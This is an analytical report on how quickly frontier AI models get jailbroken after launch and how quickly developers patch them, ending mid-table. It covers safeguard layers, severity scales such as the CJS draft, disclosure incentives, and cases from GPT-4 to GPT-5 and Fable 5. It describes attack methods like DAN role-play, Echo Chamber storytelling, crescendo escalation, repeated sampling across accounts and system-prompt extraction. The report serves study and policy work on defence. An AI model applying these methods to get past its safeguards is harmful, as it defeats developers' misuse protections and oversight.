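# How soon new frontier AI models are jailbroken after launch, and how soon the jailbreaks are patched

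## Jailbreaks, safeguards and the two intervals

A jailbreak is a way of prompting an AI model to produce output that its developer's safeguards are meant to block. Developers train their models to decline certain requests, such as those for help with malicious software or with growing a dangerous virus. Someone who jailbreaks a model keeps the request and changes the wording until the model answers. People have reported doing this to almost every frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose models available at a given time) since OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, often within hours or days of launch. The developer then tries to stop the jailbreak from working. How long each side takes, and whether either has slowed down since 2023, depends a good deal on what counts as a jailbreak and a fix.

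*Jailbroken* (2023) gives an early definition, in which an attacker who wants an on-topic answer to a forbidden prompt P submits a modified prompt P′ instead. The attacker uses an ordinary chat window and cannot see the model's internals. *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026) treats jailbreaks as a consistency failure, in which the model stops refusing a harmful request when the surface of the prompt changes but the intent does not.

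### Why a trained model can still answer

At each step, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next word or piece of a word, and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities. Refusal training, which teaches the model itself to decline harmful requests, makes it far more likely to refuse such a request than to comply, but does not reduce the chance of complying to zero.

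Some harmful requests get through even without a jailbreak. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) gave four small open models 876 plainly worded harmful requests, 20 times each, varying the random seed and the temperature (a setting that controls how often the model picks less likely words). Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the requests were refused on some runs and got partial or full help on others. Responses varied most for requests for copyrighted text and least for requests about self-harm, so some of the variation probably reflects real doubt about what counts as harmful.

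An attacker can exploit this just by repeating a request. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^K. With p at 1%, ninety attempts give about a 60% chance. For *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) sent each of 50 harmful requests 100 times, with the wording unchanged, to Llama 2, a small open model from 2023. All 50 requests got at least one response without a stock refusal phrase. A stricter automated judge, which scored whether the answer was specific and convincing, counted only half of the requests as successes, and the team had no human labels to check that judge against. These percentages don't carry over to a frontier product with other defences around it, though the same formula applies.

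Clever wording raises p. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, modelled a language model as a mixture of a well-behaved and an ill-behaved source of text, with the ill-behaved source given a small weight α. Each sentence in a prompt that the ill-behaved source is more likely to produce than the well-behaved one multiplies the odds in favour of the ill-behaved source, as evidence does in Bayes' rule. If the odds start at one in a million and each added sentence triples them, thirteen sentences bring them past even. Wolf and colleagues proved that if α is above zero and the two sources differ enough, some prompt will bring the model's behaviour arbitrarily close to that of the ill-behaved source. Training that shrinks α without removing it can therefore still leave the model open to such a prompt. However, the proof depends on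 the mixture model and doesn't estimate how many hours a person would need to find such a prompt against a real product.

Chen, Liu and Cao (2026), in *Why Do Aligned LLMs Remain Jailbreakable*, looked for the source of the vulnerability inside the network. They defined directions in which an attacker can shift an input so that the model still registers the harmful meaning but moves from refusing towards answering. In their analysis, several standard components of a language model produce such directions unless strict mathematical conditions hold. The remaining components would have to cancel these directions while still supporting harmless answers, which creates a trade-off between safety and usefulness. This result is also conditional, because it assumes a particular account of how a model represents harm.

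Developers have reached much the same practical conclusion. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that making any model fully robust is probably impossible. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) says the company expects any model to have some universal jailbreaks, which work across many different prohibited requests without being redesigned for each. Both companies aim to make jailbreaks hard to find.

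### One request through the layers

Safeguards are all the measures a developer uses to prevent misuse, and by 2026 they included more than the trained model itself. A user might, for example, ask one of OpenAI's models for an exploit (code that uses a software flaw to break into a system) and say it is for homework.

The user has to get past the model's own refusal training. OpenAI tested this layer with the other safeguards switched off, using prompts that attacker models had written to beat earlier GPT models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, the company's flagship of July 2026, refused 59% of the cybersecurity prompts, while its successor, GPT-6 Astra, refused 91.5%. On high-risk biology prompts, the refusal rate rose from 5.8% for Sol to 97.3% for Astra. The comparison favours Astra because the prompts were written to beat its predecessors. However,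 half of them came from an attacker model that was not used in Astra's training, which makes simple memorisation a less likely explanation for the improvement.

If the model starts to comply, the response can still be blocked by classifiers, which are separate automated checks that read prompts, outputs or the model's internal activity. OpenAI uses a fast classifier to spot messages about biology or cybersecurity and pass them to a slower "safety reasoner", which identifies the kind of help the response gives and blocks the dangerous kinds. For higher-risk uses, another classifier monitors the model's internal activity as it writes. If it detects a suspicious pattern, the text stops appearing on the user's screen while a further check determines whether to release it. These safeguards also miss some cases. On a deliberately difficult test set, the system around GPT-5.6 caught 94.8% of the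 biology cases and 80.6% of the cybersecurity cases.

In Anthropic's version, when a classifier blocks a request to Claude Fable 5, the company's flagship of June 2026, an older and weaker model answers instead. Anthropic also sets the classifiers to catch many requests that are probably harmless, a buffer it calls the safety margin, so an attacker who gets slightly past the boundary reaches harmless tasks rather than dangerous ones. The approach can hold up well under attack. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), a paper by Anthropic researchers, reported more than 1,700 hours of red-teaming (attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses) in which no attack got answers to all eight target questions that were as detailed as an undefended model's.

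Suppose the homework story also gets past the classifiers. The user now has the exploit, and no later check can undo that, but monitoring can still detect the jailbreak. OpenAI runs automated systems that look for unsafe patterns across conversations, and by May 2025 Anthropic was running offline classifiers, more powerful than its real-time ones, to find jailbreaks and attempted jailbreaks afterward.

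Depending on what the monitors find, OpenAI may watch the account more closely, move it to stricter blocking, cut off its access to advanced biology and cybersecurity help, or ban it. Repeated attempts count as a warning sign, so an attacker who needs ninety tries risks triggering these measures before succeeding. A patient attacker can spread the attempts over many accounts, so enforcement makes ninety tries harder but not impossible.

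A developer can change some of these layers much faster than others. It can adjust account rules within a day, because they are only policy and settings. Classifiers sit outside the main model, so a developer can retrain one without changing the model. Anthropic built and deployed a new classifier for Fable 5 in under three weeks in June 2026. A developer can also loosen classifiers this way. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced an August update that cut biology-related switches to the weaker model by about 85% in testing. Keeping safeguards separate from the model also lets Anthropic release one model as two products with different safeguards, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, as its *System Card* (2026) explains.

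The model's own refusals are the slowest safeguard to change, because changing them requires more training and another round of tests. OpenAI's big gain at this layer came with Astra, eight weeks after GPT-5.6. Training a stricter refusal boundary into the model beforehand can partly avoid the delay. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes one that the company can switch on when needed for accounts it considers higher-risk. Some jailbreaks may be slow to patch at any layer. The draft severity scale that Anthropic published in July 2026 allows for jailbreaks that exploit a fundamental capability and will take a long time to patch.

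### Who looks for jailbreaks

Hobbyists are the most visible people searching for jailbreaks. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?* (2026) cites earlier research that identified 131 jailbreak communities on Reddit, Discord and similar platforms. Hobbyists gain status from jailbreaks, and whoever posts first gets most of it. An early claim may not be a real jailbreak, though. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, a hacker known as Pliny posted a claimed jailbreak on X shortly after Fable 5's launch, and Anthropic denied that it was real.

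Security firms sell testing services or protective software, so jailbreaking a famous new model is free advertising for them, especially in launch week. The same firms have reason to keep quiet about what they find when they are under contract to a developer. Four private organisations began attacking GPT-5.6 on 3 June 2026, about five weeks before its release, and OpenAI dealt with all their findings before launch. Public counts of the days between a model's release and its jailbreaks don't include the ones they found.

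Academics gain publications from jailbreaks, and a general method matters more for publication than the date of a jailbreak. They often test models that are years behind the frontier. Two of the three models that Nguyen and colleagues tested in their October 2026 paper date from 2023.

Early testing gives government institutes time to warn ministers and developers before the public, or an enemy, gets hold of a model. The main institutes are the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). UK AISI has tested frontier systems since November 2023 and has found vulnerabilities in every one, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. Its testers found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity tasks in every round of work on GPT-5.6, often within hours, though they could see inner workings of the safeguards that no outside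 attacker would see. UK AISI reported the jailbreaks to OpenAI, which worked to reproduce and block each one by launch.

Criminals benefit from finding jailbreaks quickly and keeping them secret, since the developer will try to patch any that are published. Their jailbreaks are therefore the least likely to become public. OpenAI's threat model for GPT-5.6 includes cybercrime operations alongside terrorist groups and mid-tier states.

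### The two intervals

A jailbreak is discovered after the model launches, then reported privately or published, and then patched. A patch is a change to the model or its safeguards that stops a known jailbreak from working.

Time to first public jailbreak is the calendar time from a model's launch to the first public report of a jailbreak of a stated kind. The kind matters because some jailbreaks only get the model to answer harmless requests that the developer blocked out of caution, while others get it to answer prohibited requests across a whole field. Time to patch is the calendar time from the report or publication of a jailbreak to a working patch. People dispute where each interval should start and end, and developers can patch a jailbreak in several ways, but these definitions are enough for the example below, which uses invented numbers of days.

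| Event | Finder reports privately | Finder posts at once |
|---|---|---|
| Launch | Day 0 | Day 0 |
| Discovery | Day 2 | Day 2 |
| Private report | Day 3 | None |
| Patch | Day 12 | Day 11 |
| Publication | Day 20 | Day 2 |
| Time to first public jailbreak | 20 days | 2 days |
| Time to patch | 9 days | 9 days |

The model is equally weak in both columns and the developer equally quick, so the difference between two days and twenty comes entirely from how the finder disclosed the jailbreak. The date of discovery would reveal the most about the model's defences, but it is often not public. A genuine published jailbreak therefore puts only an upper limit on how long the model resisted attack, since a criminal or a government tester may have broken it earlier. Calendar time also does not measure how many working hours a skilled red-teamer needs, and a model will look robust for a month if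 nobody attacks it during that time.

Patching a jailbreak quickly leaves less time for misuse, but it can also make the product worse for users. In June 2026, three days after the launch of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (a version with fewer safeguards), the US government imposed export controls on both models when it learned of a reported way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. The controls barred foreign nationals from using the models. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Fable 5 returned on 1 July with a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flagged more harmless coding requests.

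The two intervals help developers decide where to put their effort. If the first public jailbreak arrives within days whatever they do, they need to find the worst ones in testing before launch. By Anthropic's count, governments, private firms and its own staff spent thousands of hours on such testing of Fable 5. Time to patch depends more on what happens after launch. OpenAI runs a rapid-response programme around the clock. Anthropic said after the suspension that it was setting up round-the-clock monitoring of the main channels for jailbreak reports, and it invited outside researchers to submit jailbreaks through HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws.

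As of mid-2026, governments had no agreed standard for deciding whether a jailbreak justifies stepping in. Anthropic's draft scale for rating jailbreaks adds up four scores, one of them for how easily an attacker could obtain the technique. A public technique gets the maximum score, and one that took months of specialist work or that a trusted finder keeps confidential gets zero, so publication alone can raise a jailbreak's rating. Officials who expect a patch within days can wait for it, but they have a much stronger case for restricting the model, as the US government did with Fable 5, if they expect the patch to take months.

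## When a model counts as launched and as jailbroken

The time to first public jailbreak depends on what counts as a launch, how harmful the output has to be to count as a jailbreak, and how much proof an observer wants. Different choices can move the start or the end by days or weeks, even if the model's defences stay the same.

### From announcement to general release

Developers often release a model in stages. They announce it, sometimes give selected customers a limited preview, and then open it to anyone who signs up or pays (general release). Outsiders can't attack a model that has only been announced, so the announcement is a poor place to start counting. It is harder to decide whether to count from the preview, because some outsiders have access by then.

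GPT-5.6 went through these stages within two weeks. According to The Hacker News' *OpenAI Previews GPT-5.6 Sol With Restricted Access and Stronger Cyber Safeguards* (2026), OpenAI opened the model to a small number of companies on Friday 26 June, as part of its engagement with the US government. OpenAI released it generally on 9 July, the date on its system card. Private red-teamers had been testing it since 3 June. Suppose someone then posted a jailbreak on 12 July, a date invented for this example.

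| Start of the count | Date | Days until the jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Private red-teaming begins | 3 June | 39 |
| Announcement and limited preview | 26 June | 16 |
| General release | 9 July | 3 |

General release is the fairest date to count from when comparing models. Few people can use a preview, the developer knows who they are, and they could lose their access by posting a jailbreak. Thirteen days of preview without a posted jailbreak is therefore weak evidence about the safeguards. If previews became more common, counting from them would also make newer models seem harder to jailbreak than older ones that went straight to the public.

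The preview still somewhat affects a count that starts at general release. It gives the developer two more weeks to fix what testers find, and it lets a preview user hold back a jailbreak and post it on release day.

Claude Fable 5 raises two further problems. The first is that Anthropic released it on 9 June alongside Mythos 5, a less guarded product with the same underlying model that went only to a small group of trusted partners. If one of those partners jailbroke Mythos 5, that would prove nothing about Fable 5's safeguards, so launch dates have to be recorded for each product rather than for the underlying model. The second problem is the suspension, which kept Fable 5 offline from 12 June until 1 July. Counting from 1 July would ignore what attackers had learned in June, while counting from 9 June includes more than two weeks in which the public had no access to the model. Keeping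 the original date and noting the gap seems the less bad option.

### How harmful the output has to be

In its GPT-5.6 system card, OpenAI describes jailbreaks as adversarial prompts designed to bypass refusal training and elicit harmful assistance. It scores answers by whether they meaningfully facilitate harm. Using an elaborate prompt to make a chatbot swear or write a rude poem doesn't meet that standard. But developers do prohibit some offensive content (OpenAI tests its models for harassment and gore), and a trick that produces it is a jailbreak, though it unlocks little else.

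OpenAI ran that jailbreak test on the model alone. ChatGPT's classifiers may still block a prompt that jailbreaks the model, so a success in such a test can't mark the end of the interval from launch to jailbreak.

Some forbidden answers are ones anyone could find in a library. SQL injection, for example, is an old attack in which someone types database commands into a web form. Fable 5's classifiers are meant to block requests to develop attacks, but tutorials on this one are widely available. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave its lowest severity rating to an example of this kind, in which the prompt broke a rule but the attacker gained nothing.

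However, a strong jailbreak can produce a mild demonstration. Someone who has found a way to get weapons instructions may publish only a textbook answer because the rest is dangerous. Outsiders can grade only what the finder has shown, so they may have to raise the grade later.

Anthropic uses three grades for output that goes beyond textbook material. The grades build on how it sorts cybersecurity requests by risk. Anthropic tries to block all requests it classes as prohibited, such as ransomware and malware development, or as high-risk dual use, such as writing exploits. Dual-use requests involve skills that both attackers and defenders need. Anthropic also blocks a large fraction of low-risk dual-use requests, such as finding software flaws that other tools can already find. These blocked low-risk requests make up much of the safety margin.

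A minor jailbreak gets only into the safety margin. A narrow jailbreak unlocks a specific harmful behaviour. Anthropic expects most narrow jailbreaks to have low to moderate severity because their narrowness limits the attacker. A universal jailbreak unlocks an entire class of harmful behaviours.

Definitions of "universal" vary in scope. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* describes a method that unblocks a wide range of cyber capabilities. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) describes jailbreaks that consistently work across a wide variety of harmful queries, without specifying a field. A technique that works for all of cybersecurity but nothing in biology is clearly universal by Anthropic's definition and arguably not by Barton-Cooper and Gleave's, so the label needs to specify a field.

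Anthropic's own labels have changed too. On 12 June it called the finding behind the government's order a potential "narrow, non-universal jailbreak". By 30 June it classed all the Fable 5 jailbreaks reported so far as minor. Others described the same episode in stronger terms. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (2026) treats the restriction on cyberattacks as bypassed, and *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, says the researchers could apparently extract information useful for attacks. Depending on how severity is graded, Fable 5 was first jailbroken within days of launch or had not yet been jailbroken by the end of June.

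Some kinds of harmful output are also harder to obtain than others. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on UK AISI's testing, Davies (2025) contrasted 5 hours to get help with biological misuse with 10 minutes to get other harmful content. These times measure attack difficulty rather than days since launch, but a thirtyfold gap is a good reason not to treat a model as having a single jailbreak.

Leaked system prompts are hard to classify. A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that a developer places before the user's conversation. Getting a model to recite it can take the same kind of trickery as a jailbreak, and hobbyists may present the result as one. Anthropic leaves these leaks out of its count because they pose no cybersecurity risk. It doesn't try to prevent them, and it publishes its system prompts.

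It makes more sense to exclude leaked system prompts for every developer, although that reasoning is weaker for a developer that tells its model to keep the prompt secret, since the leak is then output the developer meant to block. A leak might also help an attacker plan a real jailbreak. But it doesn't give anyone a weapon or an exploit, and counting it would date the first "jailbreak" of many models to when someone first extracted their instructions.

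### Claims, confirmed findings and private reports

A screenshot is weak evidence of a jailbreak. Whoever posts it may have edited it or shown the one success from a hundred attempts, and the answer may look expert but be wrong. When Fable 5 switches to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, the product notifies the user, but a cropped screenshot can easily leave out the notice and make the weaker model's answer look like Fable 5's. Pliny's disputed post about Fable 5, which SecurityWeek reported, established only the date of a claim.

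Automated tests also produce false claims. For *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), researchers at the Italian institute AI4I attacked Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 with four families of jailbreak technique, covering 7,826 harmful requests in hundreds of thousands of attempts. They sent every apparent success to a panel of three judge models and counted it only if a majority agreed, because a single judge tends to mistake too many harmless answers for harmful ones. But judging a saved answer again doesn't show that the same prompt would work a second time.

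A jailbreak claim is better supported when someone other than the finder runs the technique against the released product and gets a comparable result. But responsible finders don't publish the prompt, so often only the developer can check the claim. Because the developer would prefer the report to be false, its confirmation is strong evidence, while its denial deserves less weight.

Many findings never become public. OpenAI and Anthropic both pay outsiders for jailbreaks related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that both programmes require non-disclosure agreements. Anthropic's agreement covers even jailbreaks it has already fixed, unless it expressly consents to disclosure. The company's newer programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 has no such agreement and lets finders publish once they have coordinated the timing. The public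 record is therefore likely to show more cyber jailbreaks than biological ones, regardless of how many of each have been found.

A private report can also take months to become public. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed xAI about a universal jailbreak and got only an automated reply. His email included screenshots with redacted evidence of step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon. He and Gleave described the report ten months later, in their August 2026 article, so anyone relying on public posts in the meantime could have missed it.

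### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

The grades of minor, narrow and universal measure how much a jailbreak unlocks, but not how much an attacker gains or how easily others could use it. After the dispute over Fable 5, Anthropic drafted the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale to measure these, working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for defensive cybersecurity. The draft scale is modelled on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates ordinary software flaws from 0 to 10. A jailbreak's CJS score is the sum of its scores on four axes.

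Capability gain measures how far one successful jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, including scanners, public hacking software and other AI models. The top score of 4 is for output that matches a domain expert's work or significantly speeds experts up, with severe consequences if misused. The score drops if the model produces a few working answers among many useless ones and only an expert could tell them apart.

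Breadth is the number of distinct targets, tasks or types of attack on which the same technique works. A technique that works on a single vulnerability scores zero.

Ease of weaponization measures how little effort it takes to turn a known technique into a working attack. It scores high if one prompt is enough and low if the attacker needs many retries and skill at prompting language models. Capability gain concerns hacking skill instead, so a jailbreak can score high on one measure and low on the other.

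Discoverability, which the dates of publication affect most directly, measures how easily an attacker could obtain the technique in the first place.

The four scores are G, B, W and D. If G is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak gets CJS-0, or "Informational". Otherwise the sum G + B + W + D determines the level, up through CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium) and CJS-3 (high) to CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. Assessors may raise the result if they think the sum understates the danger, but they may not lower it. For example, they may raise it if the jailbreak produces a single devastating output, such as a new and hard-to-find flaw in widely used software, even if the technique is narrow or unreliable.

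Without the rule about zero gain, a public prompt that worked at the first try on dozens of tasks would score high on three axes even if every answer came from a beginner's tutorial. If the answers gave real gain, the same prompt would be about as severe as the scale allows. Mitchell reports that Anthropic's example of CJS-4 is a publicly shared prompt that disables safety behaviour across many offensive tasks.

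Anthropic illustrates the rule with Log4Shell, a flaw in a piece of logging software that a huge number of programs use. It became public in December 2021. If a jailbroken model had found it that month, when Anthropic assumes no other tool or model could, the gain would have been large. With invented scores of 4 for gain, 0 for breadth because this is a single vulnerability, and 2 each for ease and discoverability, the total would be 8. If a jailbroken model finds Log4Shell today, every scanner can do the same, so the gain is 0 and scoring stops without counting the other points, even though the model's output is the same.

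Rating jailbreaks against current tools makes sense for deciding what to fix first, but it is awkward for a historical record because the rating depends on the day of assessment. A jailbreak that was serious in 2023 may rate CJS-0 against the tools of 2026, and a reader who applied today's baseline to old cases would conclude that early models had hardly any serious jailbreaks. The fair comparison is with the tools available when the jailbreak became public.

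The baseline also includes other companies' models. If two rival companies release equally capable models with equally weak safeguards, each can cite the other's model and rate jailbreaks of its own as adding little. Both ratings would follow from the rule, even though an attacker would be better off than if neither model had been released.

The scale covers only cybersecurity, so it has no rating for a biology jailbreak. It may soon be succeeded by a CVSS-style rating system that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, proposed in November 2026. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026) lists capability gain, scope and ease of deployment among the proposed system's criteria, and these closely match three of Anthropic's axes. The Forum's backing would matter because it has a wider reach than the partners Anthropic named. An earlier Forum report lists OpenAI and Meta as members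 alongside Amazon, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, but does not list xAI.

### Developers as their own graders

Barton-Cooper and Gleave support the CJS draft, but a shared scale wouldn't by itself stop developers from rating jailbreaks of their own products. The two object to this practice and say that developers often use unpublished criteria that differ between companies. Developers like to advertise how well their models withstood outside testing, so they have a reason not to admit to a universal jailbreak. Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for many of these companies before release. According to the article, developers listen to FAR.AI but still dispute how severe its findings are.

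If a developer rates a universal jailbreak as narrow, the model's record shows no universal jailbreak until someone finds another, so the time from launch to the first universal jailbreak looks longer than it was.

Developers have some advantage in grading jailbreaks because they can rerun a prompt against their own systems and see which safeguard failed, which outsiders usually can't. Once the criteria are public, a company that misapplies them also runs some risk of getting caught. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want criteria detailed enough for an outside expert to apply, and a way to appeal to an independent assessor. Eventually, they want the grading done by a separate clearinghouse modelled on the centre that has coordinated reports of software flaws since 1988.

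Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* raises the same doubt about companies maintaining the scale used to judge their own models. It suggests handing the scale to a body such as OWASP, which publishes widely used guidance on software security. OWASP already has a draft scoring system for AI vulnerabilities, though it covers much more than jailbreaks. The newsletter's author is a founding member of that project, so the preference for OWASP is to be expected.

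The newsletter's other objection, which is harder to answer, is that a jailbreak score could share a defect of CVSS. CVSS rates a flaw without considering whether anyone is exploiting it or what the affected machine does, and the US cybersecurity agency has stopped using it to set repair deadlines for federal systems. One jailbreak technique might work equally well on a customer-service chatbot and on an AI agent that controls a company's live servers, but the second case is far worse. Where a model is deployed matters less for dating jailbreaks of a public chatbot, but a rating from one product may not apply to another built on the same model.

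### Working definitions

In this report, a model's launch is the day its developer first lets the general public use it, even if only paying customers or only some countries have access. Limited previews are dated separately. Later changes to the safeguards do not reset the launch date.

The first public jailbreak is the earliest public report of a technique that worked against the launched product. We state its grade and, for a universal jailbreak, the field it covers. It remains a claim until the developer or another outsider confirms it. Once confirmed, it keeps the date of the original report. A private finding counts from the day it becomes public. The grade reflects what the finder or a later tester has demonstrated, judged against the tools available at the time.

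| What the technique has produced | Grade |
|---|---|
| Rudeness, trivia or a leaked system prompt | Not a jailbreak |
| A forbidden answer that is in any library | Minor |
| Answers blocked only out of caution | Minor |
| A specific harmful behaviour and little else | Narrow |
| Harmful answers to many different prohibited requests, without a redesign for each | Universal |

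## First jailbreaks after OpenAI launches, from GPT-4 to GPT-6 Astra

People publicly claimed to have jailbroken GPT-4, GPT-4o, o3-mini, gpt-oss and GPT-5 within about a week of each launch, and within about a day for all but o3-mini. Most of these claims need caution because they rest on the finder's own screenshots. OpenAI released four flagship models in 2026, and no dated public jailbreak claim has turned up for any of them. That doesn't mean nobody jailbroke them, since people who did often had reasons not to disclose it.

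### GPT-4 and the old prompts

OpenAI released GPT-4 to paying ChatGPT users on 14 March 2023. Adversa AI, a company that sells red-teaming, claimed a jailbreak in *GPT-4 Jailbreak and Hacking via RabbitHole attack*, which gives the time as one hour in its opening lines and as a few hours further down. The page is dated 15 March but describes the launch as happening "today". The claim therefore came within about a day of the launch and probably within hours, but the one-hour figure is the company's own.

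Adversa's testers first tried a recent version of DAN ("Do Anything Now"), a popular role-play prompt that had worked very well on GPT-3.5, the previous model, but it failed on GPT-4. They then combined some of their older tricks with new ones, such as asking for harmful information alongside harmless information, and had a working prompt after a few tries. With small changes, the same approach produced phishing emails and hateful text about gay people.

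Adversa AI also got GPT-4 to reveal the start of its instructions and a secret that the testers had told it to keep. Neither counts as a jailbreak under the definitions above. The phishing emails and the hateful text do count. One approach produced both, so it was broader than a typical narrow jailbreak, but a couple of screenshots aren't enough to show that it was universal.

Alex Albert, a computer science student at the University of Washington, ran a more informative test. He kept a website that catalogued jailbreaks, and the day after GPT-4 launched, he tried all of the roughly 70 jailbreaks on it. He told his newsletter's readers in *Report #4* that only seven still worked well. OpenAI had said that GPT-4 cut harmful responses to adversarial prompts by 82% compared with GPT-3.5. Albert had assumed this figure was far too high, but after his test he thought it was about right.

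Most of the other prompts still got GPT-4 to swear or tell mildly offensive jokes, but it refused when Albert asked for something like instructions for building a weapon. If swearing counted as a jailbreak, GPT-4 would have been jailbroken at the moment of release by prompts that were already public.

On 16 March, two days after the launch, Albert posted a jailbreak of his own that got GPT-4 to give instructions for hacking a computer. He told VentureBeat that the idea and a general version of it took about a day, and he credited another jailbreaker, Vaibhav Kumar, with inspiring it. He said the hardest part was making it work for all kinds of requests. Albert was aiming for what this report calls a universal jailbreak, although the demonstration VentureBeat described covered only hacking. He did not think the jailbreak was very dangerous, and said people were overplaying the risks of the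 GPT-4 models of the time.

GPT-4 barely slowed people who could write new jailbreaks, since they needed a day or less. But most people who used jailbreaks copied them from sites like Albert's, and for them nine in ten prompts stopped giving seriously harmful answers overnight. The date of the first claim doesn't reflect that change. OpenAI had trained GPT-4 against the known prompts without fixing the underlying weakness.

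### Pliny and the launch-day post

The best-known launch-day jailbreaker is an anonymous person who posts on X as Pliny the Liberator, or Pliny the Prompter. OpenAI launched GPT-4o at 10:30 a.m. on 13 May 2024, and Pliny announced a jailbreak at 2:29 p.m. that day, according to the personal blog apurvns.pages.dev, which cites Pliny's post and a VentureBeat article. Pliny also published the method.

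The blog describes the output as nuclear weapon plans, recipes for methamphetamine and restricted medical advice. It is hard to tell from these descriptions how much the answers would have helped anyone, though they sound far worse than phishing emails. Encyclopaedias explain the basic design of a nuclear bomb, and the main obstacle to building one is getting the material. An answer that went no further than an encyclopaedia would be a minor jailbreak, while detailed engineering help would be extremely serious. A screenshot that looks technical to most readers could show either.

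On 31 January 2025 OpenAI released o3-mini, a small model in its o-series, which it trained to reason at length before answering. In early February Eran Shimony, a researcher at the security company CyberArk, told the news site Dark Reading that he had got o3-mini to explain how to attack a Windows component that handles logins. OpenAI later built classifiers to catch cyberattack requests of this kind. The first jailbreak claims against the larger models o1 and o3 are harder to date reliably.

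On 5 August 2025, the day gpt-oss launched, Pliny claimed to have jailbroken it. Screenshots appeared to show the model giving instructions for making methamphetamine, a Molotov cocktail, the nerve agent VX and malware. Unlike ChatGPT, gpt-oss is an open-weight model, so anyone can download it and run it on their own computer. There they face no OpenAI classifier or account ban, and can retry a prompt as often as they like without anybody noticing. Pliny therefore had to beat only the model's own training, and OpenAI can't patch copies that people have already downloaded.

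According to apurvns.pages.dev, Pliny has jailbroken every major model since GPT-4o, sometimes within minutes of launch. There is less dated evidence for OpenAI's models than this claim suggests. Pliny's posts also announce successes without counting failed attempts, and Anthropic disputes the post about Fable 5. Still, an experienced jailbreaker starts launch day with techniques that worked on earlier models, so the four hours went into adapting and testing them rather than inventing them.

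### Three companies and GPT-5

GPT-5 is the best-documented case. OpenAI launched it on 7 August 2025 with a new kind of safety training called safe completions. Earlier models had learned to either answer a request or refuse it, while GPT-5 learned to give as much help as it safely could, which suits questions that have both harmless and harmful uses. An OpenAI spokesperson said the model had undergone about 5,000 hours of internal and external red-teaming, according to SC Media's *GPT-5 jailbreaks reported despite OpenAI’s new safety-training method*. But three security companies, NeuralTrust, SPLX and Tenable, said they had jailbroken it within a day.

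*GPT-5 Jailbreak with Echo Chamber and Storytelling* (Jordà, 2025) describes a small NeuralTrust test of a manual attack on gpt-5-chat, one of several models that OpenAI launched under the GPT-5 name. The attacker plants a few suggestive words in a harmless request, then asks the model to develop a story from them. Each turn asks for a little more detail, and the model tends to stay consistent with the story it has already told. No single message openly asks for anything forbidden.

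The company chose one target, instructions for a Molotov cocktail, and got them in three messages. Jordà reports a "successful instance" but gives no success rate. The published excerpt responsibly leaves out the instructions, so readers can't judge how good they were.

NeuralTrust jailbroke GPT-5 with Echo Chamber, a technique it had introduced in late June, about six weeks before the launch, according to Security Boulevard's *It Took a Day for SPLX, NeuralTrust to Jailbreak OpenAI’s GPT-5*. Techzine's *GPT-5 jailbroken within 24 hours* adds that the attack needed no inside access and reportedly worked on Grok-4 and Gemini too. The one-day interval between launch and jailbreak is therefore mostly evidence that GPT-5 shared a weakness with its rivals.

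Tenable used a similar approach called crescendo, in which the attacker starts with innocent questions and escalates. Its researchers posed as a history student with a growing interest in Molotov cocktails and got a full recipe after four questions. Tenable (2025) says this happened within 24 hours of the release, but the company's post is dated 11 August. Tenable may therefore have found its jailbreak as early as the others did, but it published up to three days after them.

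On the scale used here, getting a model to explain how to make a Molotov cocktail is a minor jailbreak, because anyone can find a recipe in a library. People have been writing about how to make one, a bottle of fuel with a burning rag, since the 1930s. Both companies described their result as dangerous, and Tenable called the Molotov cocktail an explosive. Testers like it as a target because OpenAI clearly forbids it and a success is easy to recognise. The grade would be much higher if the same method had produced instructions for a nerve agent, but neither company reported trying that.

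SPLX's *GPT-5 Under Fire*, published on 8 August 2025, reports a far larger test, with more than 1,000 automated attacks in four categories. Security included jailbreaks and attempts to plant hostile instructions or extract private data. Safety covered harmful content and potential for misuse. Business alignment measured whether the model stuck to its assigned job, for example by declining unrelated tasks and not promoting competitors. Trustworthiness covered made-up facts, spam and manipulation.

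The company ran the attacks on both GPT-5 and GPT-4o with no system prompt, with a short set of safety instructions, and with a longer "hardened" set written by its own software. Higher scores are better, and the table rounds them to whole numbers.

| System prompt | Model | Overall | Security | Safety | Business alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | GPT-5 | 11 | 2 | 14 | 2 |
| None | GPT-4o | 29 | 82 | 20 | 0 |
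| Basic | GPT-5 | 57 | 43 | 57 | 43 |
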